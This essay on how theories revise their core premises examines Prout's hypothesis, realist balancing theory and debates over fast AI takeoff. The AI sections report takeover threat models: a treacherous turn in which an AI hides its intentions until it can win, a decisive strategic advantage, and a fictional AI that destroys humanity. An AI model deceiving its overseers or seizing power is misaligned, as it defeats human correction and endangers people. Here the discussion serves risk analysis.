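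Prout's supporters deserve only part of the credit, though. Lakatos calls the step a side-result of progress in a distant research programme, and remarks that Proutians never dreamt of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements. The physicists who studied radioactivity would presumably have found isotopes even if every chemist had given up on Prout in 1860. Marignac turned out to be partly right, but his loyalty to the law probably did little to help physicists discover isotopes.

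Lakatos nevertheless claims that there was never any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. This fits awkwardly with his advice elsewhere in the same volume on degenerating programmes. He says people may rationally stay with them, but journals should refuse papers that only reassert the position or absorb contrary evidence by changing words, and research foundations should deny funding. He cites Soddy's contribution as an example of a shift that can revive a degenerating programme. If Prout's programme was degenerating in the 1880s, an editor who followed Lakatos's advice might have turned away its defenders a generation before physicists partly vindicated them.

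It is also hard to say whether the core survived, because Lakatos describes it in two ways. In 1970 he wrote that the programme rested on the idea that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms. In a 1971 paper he gave its hard core as the claim that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, and said that the programme was later "carried through". The discovery of the neutron refuted the idea about hydrogen, while the claim about whole numbers survived only approximately and with a new meaning of "pure".

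### What Prout believed

Lakatos writes in his main text that Prout knew there were many anomalies and blamed them on impure samples. But in a footnote he calls this account "rational reconstruction rather than actual history" and says that Prout denied there were any anomalies, claiming for instance that chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36.

Such a reconstruction tells events as they would have gone if everyone had reasoned well. Lakatos thought that historians should write one first, then compare it with the actual events and criticise both. He said that he did not seriously attempt the comparison in his 1970 paper. In 1971 he wrote that "the Proutian programme is not Prout's programme", since Prout never articulated it. He thought historians can often judge only with hindsight what a programme contained and whether it succeeded. He therefore included electron spin in Niels Bohr's 1913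 programme because it fitted the original outline naturally, though he granted that Bohr may not have thought of it.

Thomas Kuhn objected that a historian would not include a factual report that he knows to be false, let alone write a footnote pointing it out. In *Beyond footnotes*, Schindler rejects distortion as a general method but considers this instance minor. He agrees with the philosopher Ian Hacking that Lakatos would have helped his own case by putting the facts about Prout in the main text. Lakatos later called his advice about footnotes an "unsuccessful joke" and denied ever having written history that way, but Schindler notes that he had done so with Prout.

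Schindler's verdict is fair if the question is whether the programme made progress, since that depends on isotopes and not on Prout's state of mind. The distortion matters more if the question is when someone chose the core. In Lakatos's main text, Prout sees contrary evidence and protects his claim from it, as proponents of a research programme are supposed to. In the footnote, Prout thinks the measurements agree with his claim, so he has nothing to protect it from. Another footnote quotes the opening of the 1815 paper, where Prout hopes that somebody will examine his conclusions and "verify or refute" them. Lakatos reads this as a sign that Prout understood his programme's method, but it can equally suggest that Prout did not regard the claim as irrefutable.

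### Choosing the core after the fact

Apparently nobody chose a core for Prout's hypothesis before the anomaly appeared. Marignac defended the hypothesis with Stas's figures in front of him, and he had already been willing to halve the unit. Soddy's generation changed the meaning of "pure element" about a century after chemists first measured chlorine's atomic weight. Lakatos assigned the core later still, when he knew the outcome. A critic who requires proponents to fix their core in advance would have to reject one of the examples Lakatos used to explain what a good research programme is.

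The success of Prout's programme is weak evidence that later redescriptions of a core are usually sound, so it doesn't show that proponents can safely choose the core late. A historian who picks the core after the discovery of isotopes can pick whatever isotopes did not refute. Lakatos also had a reason to find a core that survived, because he thought a theory of scientific rationality gains support when it makes more of the history of science look rational. If he had chosen an abandoned idea as his example, nobody would have had much reason to restate its core generously.

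People in the middle of a dispute, such as the one about AI risk, don't know how it will end, but they can still judge a revision by the consequences they can already examine. Chemists at the time could see that Marignac's halving of the unit made the claim harder to refute, whereas Soddy's isotope theory gave them new samples to weigh.

Soddy was less careful about the history. In 1932 he wrote that the hypothesis Prout had "thrown out so lightly" had become the cornerstone of modern theories of the atom. He left out the changes to the unit and to the meaning of "pure", one of which he had made himself. In the terms used earlier for the AI debate, the isotope theory was a legitimate repair, and calling it a clarification of what Prout had meant would be inaccurate. The weighings of lead support the repaired theory however its history is described.

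## Realism in international relations: a dispute over what the theory had always said

Lakatos described the core of Prout's hypothesis in two ways, even though the hypothesis had one author and fitted into a sentence. Political realism is harder to pin down because it is a family of theories developed by dozens of scholars. Realists hold, roughly, that states compete for power and security, that no higher authority protects them from one another, and that governments are unwise to base foreign policy on morality. From the late 1980s, several realists revised the theory's best-known prediction because some cases didn't fit it. Critics replied that these revisions kept only the theory's name.

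### Waltz's prediction

Hans Morgenthau's *Politics among Nations* (1948) was the leading realist text after the Second World War. Morgenthau thought a balance of power grew naturally out of the struggle between states, but doubted that it worked well. Kenneth Waltz made balancing a law in *Theory of International Politics* (1979).

1. States live in anarchy, meaning that no government stands above them.
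2. They want to survive, and they cannot count on anyone else to protect them.
3. So when one state grows strong enough to dominate, others arm themselves or form alliances against it.
4. Balances of power therefore tend to form, whether or not anyone intends them.

The alternative to balancing is bandwagoning, which for Waltz means allying with the strongest power. He thought this dangerous, because the strongest power might then dominate its own allies. He wrote that balance-of-power politics would prevail wherever units that wish to survive exist under anarchy. He did not claim that balancing keeps the peace, since states may have to fight to restore a balance.

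In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, the political scientist John Vasquez (1997) says that one of the theory's few unambiguous predictions is Waltz's view that states typically balance. Waltz published this view before the research that tested it.

### Three revisions

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) examined alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. Walt found that states balanced more often than they bandwagoned, but they balanced against the most threatening state, which was not always the most powerful. He saw the same pattern in the Cold War. The American alliance was much stronger than the Soviet one, so states that balanced against power should have sided with Moscow, but many sided with Washington because the Soviet Union frightened them more. Walt treated power as one source of threat, alongside nearness, offensive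 weapons and apparent intentions, and he called his theory a refinement of the traditional one.

In 1990, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder addressed a gap in Waltz's theory. Waltz had said that in a multipolar world, one with several great powers, states were liable to two opposite errors. They might follow a reckless ally into war, which Christensen and Snyder called chain-ganging, or leave others the burden of stopping a dangerous state, which they called buck-passing. Waltz's theory did not predict which error states would make. Christensen and Snyder proposed that states chain-gang when they believe attackers have the advantage, as before 1914, and pass the buck when they believe defenders do, as in the 1930s.

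Randall Schweller (1994) went further, arguing in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that states join the stronger side in a conflict more often than the weaker. Italy's entry into the war in June 1940, when Germany had nearly beaten France, fits this pattern. He argued that Waltz had missed such cases by considering only states that want to keep what they have. He also claimed that his theory was more truly realist than Waltz's, because earlier realists had assumed that states seek to expand. Vasquez points out that part of the disagreement comes from Schweller's change to the definition of bandwagoning, which he extended to any siding with the stronger party, even one that posed no threat to the state that joined it.

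In the same year the historian Paul Schroeder, who was not a realist, disputed the prediction. He surveyed European politics from 1648 to 1945 and found that threatened states often hid, joined the stronger side or tried to rise above the conflict. Several left the first coalition against revolutionary France after 1793, although Waltz's theory implies that they should have stayed. In Schroeder's account, those that later resisted Napoleon did so because France kept attacking them.

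### Heads, I win

Vasquez used Lakatos to argue that this research was degenerating. In his view the revisers introduced new concepts only to explain away contrary evidence, and their revisions had not led to any unexpected predictions that held up when tested. Between them they had also made contradictory predictions, so at least one was likely to succeed. He argued that whether a state opposed the strongest power, opposed the most threatening power or joined the stronger side, some realist would now count its behaviour as confirmation.

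Vasquez was particularly doubtful about Walt's word "refinement". For Morgenthau and Waltz, a stronger state is a threat because nobody can know how it will use its strength later. He argued that if states respond to threat and largely ignore power, something may be wrong with the realist picture, and that the phrase "balance of threat" disguises the problem by sounding like "balance of power".

This criticism of the wording is fair, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the individual theories. Walt's theory implies that a weak aggressor can provoke more opposition than a strong but peaceful state, and anyone can check this in regions he had not studied. In 1988 Walt published a study of alliances in Southwest Asia, which he cited in his reply but which is not among Vasquez's references. Christensen and Snyder made Waltz's theory easier to refute by saying which of two errors to expect,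 where Waltz had allowed either.

Vasquez has better objections to the content of Christensen and Snyder's claim. Britain hesitated more about going to war in 1914 than in 1939, which is the reverse of what they should expect. Scholars have also struggled to establish whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in a given period. Christensen and Snyder therefore relied on which side leaders believed had the advantage, which Vasquez thought moved the explanation from realism into psychology.

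Schweller was disputing Walt's theory, not trying to protect it from counterevidence, and neither man claimed that every outcome supported him. A group of rival theories, such as realism, is always harder to refute than any one of them, which is no fault in the individual theories. The mistake is to count any one theory's success as support for the whole group.

Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman came close to doing this when they answered Schroeder in 1995. They listed balancing, bandwagoning, hiding, expansion and preventive war as responses that neorealism, the newer realism of Waltz and others, allows. They concluded that no evidence could fit a neorealist reading better. According to Vasquez, the only behaviour they counted against neorealism was a state putting others' interests before its own. They also argued that Waltz expects some failures to balance in a multipolar world, so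 the failures before the two world wars did not disconfirm his theory. Vasquez answered that Waltz tends to treat only the years after 1945 as truly bipolar, which would exclude almost all of history from the test.

### Five replies, several cores

The *American Political Science Review* printed five replies to Vasquez in December 1997. The respondents disagreed with him, but also with one another about which theory was being judged.

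In *Evaluating Theories*, Waltz (1997) objected that Vasquez had treated all realists as sharing one paradigm, or set of basic assumptions, although traditional realists and structural realists like Waltz assume different things. On this view, each theory should be judged separately, and Waltz is not responsible for Schweller's appeal to Morgenthau. Waltz added that explanation, not prediction, is the final test of a theory, and that the results of tests are always open to question. But his own theory was meant to explain why states regularly balance, and if they do not, as Schroeder's history suggests, it explains something that rarely happens.

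Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, took nearly the opposite view of which theories belong to realism. He treated it as a single, diverse research programme, and said that Vasquez had mistaken ordinary disagreement within it for degeneration. He also objected that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected Lakatos's model. Christensen and Snyder (1997) could not use that objection, because in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances* they claimed to satisfy Lakatos's criteria. They said that their theory explained more than Waltz's, that researchers had applied it successfully to new areas, and that it added no assumption contradicting the original core. The last point is the weakest, because an assumption unrelated to the core would not contradict it either.

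Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, proposed his own core for realism, writing that all realists believe that groups struggle perpetually for security, prestige and power, and that human reason cannot create a world of peace and harmony. Almost any alliance fits this core, so it protects the programme well but predicts little. He also said that the new research did not disconfirm Waltz's balancing proposition, a milder position than the one Vasquez had found in his 1994 article. He explained this by saying that Waltz had a theory of international politics, which the newer writers were turning into a theory of foreign policy. This distinction has some merit, since many states can join the strongest side before a balance eventually forms. But Waltz had also written that the system induces states to balance, which is a claim about what states do.

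Elman and Elman (1997) made the strongest argument about the core in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, where they accused Vasquez of confusing the neorealist programme with the claim that balancing is a common foreign policy. They could point to Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), which scholars on both sides counted as neorealist. The book appeared thirteen years before Schroeder's article and does not treat balancing as the prevalent strategy. Saying that neorealism never required balancing is therefore an accurate clarification if neorealism includes Gilpin. It would be false to say the same of Waltz, and in 1995 the Elmans had conceded that Schroeder's evidence was a problem for Waltz's theory.

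### "Is Anybody Still a Realist?"

Vasquez thought that realists were protecting their theory with too many excuses, while Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, thought that they were abandoning its core premises. In a working paper of the same title, Legro and Moravcsik (1998) had said that they would not object if realists had expanded their theory by elaborating a fixed set of core premises. They argued that realists had instead dealt with anomalies by borrowing from rival theories, which explain state behaviour by domestic politics, international institutions or shared beliefs. In their view, this left realism with little more than the idea that states act rationally in anarchy, which many of those rivals also accept.

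Legro and Moravcsik proposed a narrower core for realism, consisting of rationality, scarcity and the causal importance of the distribution of material capabilities, such as armies and industry. They accepted mixed explanations, but objected when a scholar explained an alliance partly by power and partly by domestic politics and then reported a success for realism.

Five scholars answered them in the same journal, *International Security*, in an exchange titled *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm? (Or Was Anybody Ever a Realist?)* (2000). William Wohlforth argued that scholars should debate "real schools of international relations scholarship", not imaginary ones. Gunther Hellmann asked whether anybody had ever firmly held a fixed set of core assumptions. Schweller would let realists add other factors as long as these were consistent with the core. Jeffrey Taliaferro would let them do so until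 domestic politics and ideology became the main causes of a state's policy. Legro and Moravcsik replied that such rules were biased, since nobody had explained why a mixed theory should count as realist rather than liberal.

Peter Feaver suggested a different kind of core. He granted that states often fail to act as realists recommend, and took the theory's central claim to be that the international system punishes them for it. Failures to balance would then be test cases for the theory rather than anomalies. Legro and Moravcsik liked this as a research topic but objected that the "system" consists of other states, which will reliably punish a careless state only if most of their leaders think like realists most of the time, the claim Feaver had given up.

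By this point several statements of what realists share were in print.

| Source | Date | What realists share |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | 1997 | States are the most important actors; international and domestic politics differ sharply; international relations is a struggle for power and peace |
| Schweller | 1997 | Groups struggle perpetually for security, prestige and power; reason cannot bring lasting harmony |
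| Legro and Moravcsik | 1999 | Rationality, scarcity and the causal importance of material capabilities |
| Taliaferro, as quoted by Legro and Moravcsik | 2000 | Anarchy, relative power and trends in power are the main causes of foreign policy and international outcomes |

None of the four lists mentions balancing, not even the one by Vasquez, who considered it central to realism and judged the programme by it. All four were written after research had cast doubt on balancing. Legro and Moravcsik openly described a paradigm as a reconstruction made after the fact, citing Lakatos for the idea. Like the people they criticised, they drew up their list in retrospect, but they specified which arguments it would exclude.

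### Why nobody had a list

Waltz had the authority to state what his own theory claimed, and he did so in 1979. Nobody had that authority over realism, which, as Schweller observed, is a political philosophy as well as a research programme. People can belong to a philosophical tradition by sharing its outlook, without accepting a set of premises. Agreement also became harder with time. Few people would have lost anything by accepting a list of premises drawn up in 1979, but Legro and Moravcsik's 1999 list excluded recent work by Walt, Snyder and Schweller, among others, which gave those scholars an obvious reason to reject it.

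A charge of changing the story has to name someone who told it both ways, because a school of thought cannot retract a premise as an author can. Vasquez's article mostly shows different people saying different things, and the charge against "defenders" of the AI risk argument has the same weakness. Anyone who defends a whole school has a similar problem, since Gilpin's book cannot show what Waltz believed.

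The dispute was never settled. *Realism and the Balancing of Power* (Elman and Vasquez, 2003) reprinted the 1997 articles with new contributions, and the publisher recommended the book to students as a chance to reach their own conclusions. In 2017 Kevin Narizny's critique of "the newest realism" in *International Security* returned to the question of how much domestic politics a realist theory can contain. Rosato, Parent and colleagues, again including Taliaferro, debated it with him in the journal.

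## Fast takeoff: was it a premise of the AI risk argument or an expectation beside it?

While no single author could speak for realism, a handful of people wrote most of the literature on fast takeoff. Their writings are dated, so we can check which of them used a sudden jump in AI capability as a premise and which only expected one. The answer depends partly on what each of them meant by "fast."

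### Three measures of speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measured takeoff speed by world output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expected a slow takeoff because people usually make a slightly worse version of a thing before they make the thing itself. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

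| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore bring the fastest growth in the history of the world economy, and it would not leave a century for adjustment.

Calendar time and economic output can also give different measures of takeoff speed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until just before it transforms everything. Output in that world fails Christiano's test even though the technology never jumped. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to ask how many years of ordinary progress in physical technology would happen in one calendar year once AI does all the scientists'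 thinking.

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff in 2008, was concerned with how fast a single AI system would grow relative to the entire rest of the world. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying that he never disputed that an AI economy would grow faster than today's. So people can agree that growth will be explosive and still disagree about whether one system will outgrow everyone else.

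### The case for a jump and the case against

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate on a blog, and in 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work for decades. Yudkowsky expected one AI to quickly pull far ahead of the others, and during the debate he defined "fast" as weeks or hours, not years or decades.

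Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff was that AI could work on improving AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in Astral Codex Ten, retells the argument. Minds running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would expect such minds to need another year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips, just because human engineers do.

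Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration would begin earlier and more gently, and people would see it coming.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that humans have nearly the same brain design as chimpanzees but vastly more effect on the world, so a small change in design can hugely increase ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. He said AI developers look for usefulness directly and would make such improvements as they went. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to hire salespeople. Its revenue will jump when it hires some, but few real companies make that mistake. Yudkowsky answered that the chimpanzee example still shows what is possible, since evolution added many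 abilities at once by changing rather few genes.

Each side had favourable cases from the history of technology. AlphaGo broke the trend of earlier Go programs, whereas chess engines improved steadily for decades. By 2013 Yudkowsky had concluded that such comparisons could not settle the matter. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side write down how much improvement a given investment in intelligence would produce, and state formally which possibilities it thought history had already falsified. If both sides had done this at the time, critics and defenders would have much less to argue about now.

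### Lists from 2012 to 2015

Several authors summarised the risk argument in these years, before large language models existed. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), an outline on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, made a rapid increase in intelligence one of the three main parts of the debate. It called this the explosion thesis, and the other two were an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis.

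Yudkowsky gave his own summary in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (May 2013). The first thesis is the intelligence explosion. He writes that a sufficiently smart AI will find large gains that it can make quickly and reinvest, for example by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time, and that it will reach very high intelligence before these quick gains run out. The other four theses are instrumental convergence and the claims that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, that human values are complicated, and that a system which gets 90% of them right may still produce almost nothing we value.

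If we remove the intelligence explosion from Yudkowsky's argument, his claim that a powerful machine would turn out badly if given a grab-bag of nice-sounding goals still follows from the theses about values. But two of his other claims depend on the explosion. He says that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, partly because its goals must stay the same through a billion successive self-modifications, and he concludes that a careful project needs some head start over careless ones. In this text, then, the explosion was a premise for some of the conclusions, and Yudkowsky introduces all five theses as the basis of MIRI's strategic views.

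In the preface to his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI is near. He made no such disclaimer about speed, and he said he would study the kinetics of an intelligence explosion. When he later explained why doom might be the default outcome, he started from the idea that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to get its way against everyone else. He did not commit to one account of how the jump would happen. He suggested, among other possibilities, that a single missing insight might hold up human-level AI for a long time, so that a system would leap from below the human level to far above it once someone found the insight.

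In July 2015 MIRI published Nate Soares's *Four Background Claims*, which he described as his attempt to state the most important premises behind the institute's mission.

1. Humans have a general ability to solve problems across many fields.
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans.
3. If people create highly intelligent AI systems, those systems' decisions will shape the future.
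4. Such systems will not be beneficial by default.

He wrote that these four "form the core" of the argument that AI is important. An intelligence explosion through self-improvement is not one of them, so a defender can cite a MIRI text that left it out three years before OpenAI's first GPT model.

Soares does bring up speed when defending his third claim, though. He argues that a machine that does science better than people could "quickly gain" an advantage over humanity, especially if it can copy itself, acquire hardware or improve its own software. He calls this claim the most uncertain on his list. Improving its own software is only one of several routes he mentions, so his argument doesn't depend on it.

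His 2015 conclusion was also weaker than the one he defends today. He concluded then that superintelligent systems would have either an extremely good or an extremely bad effect, and that research on making them safe deserved more attention. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky concluded that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. The four claims that sufficed for the 2015 conclusion may not be enough to support the later one.

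### Three steps that needed a jump

In February 2019 Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, finished an essay on how the arguments for working on AI risk had shifted. He argued that Bostrom's book assumes a discontinuous jump in the ability of one AI system, and that three steps in its argument depend on this jump: the system gains a decisive advantage, people cannot solve the alignment problem (getting an AI system to want what its makers intended) by trial and error, and the system turns on them after hiding its intentions. Adamczewski noted that newer arguments did not assume such a jump but were worked out in much less detail.

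**One system's advantage.** Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the lead that one project has over the next. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. If its takeoff lasts a week, it finishes before any other project starts. If its takeoff lasts ten years, rivals are going through their own takeoffs for the last nine and a half years, and no single project need end up in charge.

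Christiano and Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, argue instead from the gap between AI systems in general and people, which can grow while many AI systems stay level with one another. If these systems run the economy and their goals are slightly off, human values may gradually stop mattering. This supports the claim that people lose control, but not the claim that one machine seizes power. Adamczewski thought that Christiano and Grace left open whether the harm would amount to an existential catastrophe. They also have to explain why people would not correct the systems along the way, an explanation that Bostrom's sudden jump had made unnecessary.

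Bostrom described an early version of deceptive alignment that he called a treacherous turn, where the AI strikes once it is strong enough to win. Adamczewski objected that if abilities grow gradually, people should first meet AI systems that try to deceive them and do it badly.

Yudkowsky answered an objection of this kind in his exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what its actions mean would not strike, because it would expect to get caught, but an AI that could hide everything would. The ability to hide improves smoothly, but the behaviour changes suddenly because the incentives do. Earlier, a simpler AI might learn to avoid whatever its operators punish, and he expected the operators to be pleased with it.

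This reply fills most of the role the jump used to have in the argument, and Yudkowsky gave it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It depends on the AI judging correctly when it would get caught, from the first time the question arises. If some systems misjudge, people will see failed attempts. Yudkowsky allowed for that too, writing that the operators might then back off but would not manage to fix the system, and that some other developer would press on. So a warning helps only if people can fix what they find and competitors wait while they do.

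The third step has caused the most argument because engineers usually make things safe by trial and error, letting them fail and then repairing them.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky replaces the third step with the idea of a single critical try. In "AGI Ruin", his list of reasons for pessimism from June 2022, he wrote that people must get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. By then he treated fast capability gains as a separate point, and he wrote in another entry that they seem likely and might break many safeguards at once.

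Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains the idea with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The general's employer feels safe because the army grows so slowly. But however slowly it grows, there is a first day on which the general can stage a successful coup, and tests of his loyalty before that day may be poor evidence of what he does after it.

One objection is that there may be no critical try. On this view, AI systems will take over more and more of the world's work in successive waves, and no single release will decide the outcome. A critic of MIRI's position compares the process to genetic engineering. Engineered people might eventually surpass everyone else and hold most of the power, without anyone having built "the superhuman" on a particular day. Power does often seem to change hands this way, but that is less reassuring about the outcome, because a gradual loss of control can be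 as permanent as a sudden one.

The other objection accepts that there will be a critical try and denies that people will face it unprepared. By then they would have worked with many weaker systems and could use some of them for safety research. Here the number of earlier attempts matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a 20% chance of finding and fixing the fatal flaw in each generation of AI systems. After one generation the flaw remains with probability 80%, and after ten with probability

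$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

If the chance of removing the flaw is only 2% per generation, the flaw survives ten generations with probability 0.98¹⁰, about 82%. Fast takeoff supported the case for danger by keeping the number of generations small. The critical-try argument doesn't specify that number, so a defender who expects a slow takeoff and remains nearly certain of catastrophe has to believe that almost nothing we learn from each generation carries over.

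Bensinger believes something close to this. He grants that more time would help, but only as much as having ten years instead of one would help an alchemist turn lead into gold. He thinks that developers patch surface faults without understanding their causes, and that these patches will fail in systems much smarter than the ones they were made for. That is a substantive claim about AI research, and outsiders can test it against what safety researchers achieve. The claim that there is only one critical try does not replace the old premise by itself, but it may when combined with this one.

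### Garfinkel and the ten-year window

Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known criticism of what he called the classic arguments. In an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), he objected that these arguments often involve a massive jump in the abilities of a single system, and that it isn't clear why we should expect one. If progress is smooth, he argued, people are more likely to have institutions in place and will probably see small failures before large ones. He did not think smooth progress would be enough to solve the problem, noting that the response to climate change has been inadequate even though everyone has seen it coming.

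Garfinkel also compared the arguments to a mathematical proof that fails as written but might be repaired by removing or replacing the troublesome assumption. In a later discussion he described an "intuitive core" of the case for concern, the worry that if AI systems become more powerful than we are and their goals differ from ours, perhaps too subtly for us to notice, we could not stop them from doing things we don't want. He wrote that very fast progress was a key part of the classic arguments but not of this core. So in 2020 Garfinkel held that the premise was essential to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's version but that a reasonable concern might remain without it, a view that both sides of the later quarrel could have accepted.

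In 2022 he returned to the point and said it was fair to call fast takeoff a core premise of the classic arguments, not an incidental or secondary one. One defender replied that the core premise was a takeoff lasting anywhere between one week and ten years. The defender thought Yudkowsky himself expected something nearer a week than a year, but that the difference hardly affected the basic argument.

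In this reply, the defender concedes that speed was a premise and disputes only the number. Ten years is about 520 times as long as a week, so the new range rules out far less than "weeks or hours" did, and it includes all of Bostrom's moderate takeoffs and a few of his fast ones. The defender also said that things would look very different if AI spent more than five years at around the human level, which is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of ten. Still, he may be right about what the argument requires. A year is a short time to notice an unfamiliar fault, understand it, and persuade rival companies and governments to act on it. The trial-and-error step depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the time people need to respond, and neither Bostrom's bands nor Christiano's doublings measure that time.

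### Collier, MacAskill and the replies

The quarrel started again in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In her review, Clara Collier was baffled that the book gave the intelligence explosion two sentences in the introduction and never argued for it. She considered the idea "load-bearing for everything that follows", and pointed out that the neural networks behind current AI had improved continuously and predictably.

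Max Harms of MIRI replied that the argument did not depend on an intelligence explosion, and that seeing this was one of the most useful things he personally had got from the book. He learned this in 2025, so he was not claiming that everyone at MIRI had always known it. Harms agreed that a long, slow period with weaker systems would be useful, but said it would not give people more than one try at the goal.

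The book's fictional disaster supports him. Its AI, called Sable, considers explosive self-improvement but decides against it, because it has not worked out how to make a smarter successor share its goals. It destroys humanity with roughly human-level ability. Bensinger says the story assumes no new feedback loop, "partly to help show that this is inessential". In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call a self-improvement explosion decently likely but say their conclusion doesn't require one.

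They still use the possibility of sudden thresholds, but to argue that people should act before AI is visibly ahead of them. Speed was part of the explanation of why AI is dangerous in 2013, whereas in 2025 it helps explain why waiting is dangerous.

Collier was therefore mistaken about the story, but she raised a good question. If the authors do not rely on a jump, they should explain why people would learn too little from years of experience with weaker systems. A reader who is not convinced by that explanation has no reason to find the conclusion nearly certain.

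The philosopher Will MacAskill pressed this point harder. He argued that as AI passes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence, people could use each generation of AI to help align the next, and would learn a good deal about what the first superintelligent systems would be like. He thought it misguided to say that a gradual ramp-up has little or no value on the grounds that humanity gets only one try anyway.

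Bensinger answered that a soft takeoff is safer than a fast one only as a 200-foot cliff is safer than a 2,000-foot one. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's dragon analogy, this comparison assumes its conclusion. He made better arguments elsewhere in the same reply. AI systems in the middle period might be as stumped by alignment as everyone else, or confidently wrong about it, or unwilling to help. Any system clever enough to solve the problem might also be clever enough to notice that its goals differ from its makers'. MacAskill's answer to this last point is to control such systems or make deals with them, and people can debate that without settling what MIRI believed in 2013.

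### Is there an anomaly at all?

The accusation requires evidence against fast takeoff. Critics usually cite the smooth improvement of AI up to 2025, but people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one should both expect smooth progress before takeoff begins. Bostrom's takeoff starts at human-level AI, and Cotra's fast and slow scenarios both describe what happens after AI can do all of a scientist's thinking.

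A simple model shows why. Suppose that AI research consists of steps which have to follow one another, and that AI systems do a share *s* of them in almost no time. Research then runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

With a quarter of the steps automated, research goes a third faster. With half automated it goes twice as fast, with 90% ten times, and with 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so an observer who sees only the early part cannot tell how far it will go. The model favors fast takeoff because it ignores the limited supply of computers for experiments, which could slow research however quickly AI systems think. But it implies that the way progress changes as AI systems take over more of the research is much better evidence about takeoff speed than the smooth record up to 2025.

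Even MacAskill, who is far more optimistic than MIRI, expects a large acceleration. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year. He gives much larger explosions a 10–20% probability.

A better candidate for an anomaly is Alexander's 2022 description of how a fast takeoff would look to people living through it. They would have little warning, and conventional wisdom would still put transformative AI thirty years away. Cotra now observes that even people who are relatively sceptical of the risk often expect artificial general intelligence within five or ten years, so whatever happens next will not take a complacent world by surprise in the way Alexander described. Alexander was summarising a view, not defending it, so the failed prediction counts more against a common picture of fast takeoff than against anything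 Yudkowsky endorsed.

In 2021, Yudkowsky forecast that world output would stay on trend until a sudden end. Ordinary growth figures cannot contradict that forecast. This makes it difficult to test before it is too late, which is a serious weakness, but it also means critics cannot count those figures as a refutation.

### Hanson's and Christiano's own forecasts

People who expected gradual progress have also made claims that went wrong. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be uploads, or computer copies of individual human brains. Alexander judges that this has become less likely because machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading. Soares also names Hanson as someone who has defended versions of the view that people have a collection of special-purpose skills rather than general intelligence. That view is hard to reconcile with a single network that writes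 code, translates and passes law exams.

Hanson can give up his view about uploads without much weakening his case for gradual takeoff. He based that case mainly on economic history, and new technology can spread gradually whatever kind of mind it runs on. Giving up his view about special-purpose skills would weaken the case more. If ability comes from thousands of separate skills, no single project can gain all of them at once, which was a reason to expect gradual progress. A follower who now says Hanson never needed this view should have to show an early text that supports the claim, as a follower of Yudkowsky should. In Hanson's favor, nothing up to 2025 looked like one system outgrowing the rest of the world, which is what he said he was disputing.

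Christiano committed himself more precisely than anyone else here by attaching probabilities. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. According to Bensinger, Christiano said in 2022 that he might move to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he did lose it. That change, from odds of 1 to 2 to odds of 1 to 1, treats the result as twice as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't. Because Christiano said beforehand how much the evidence would count, nobody has to infer it afterward.

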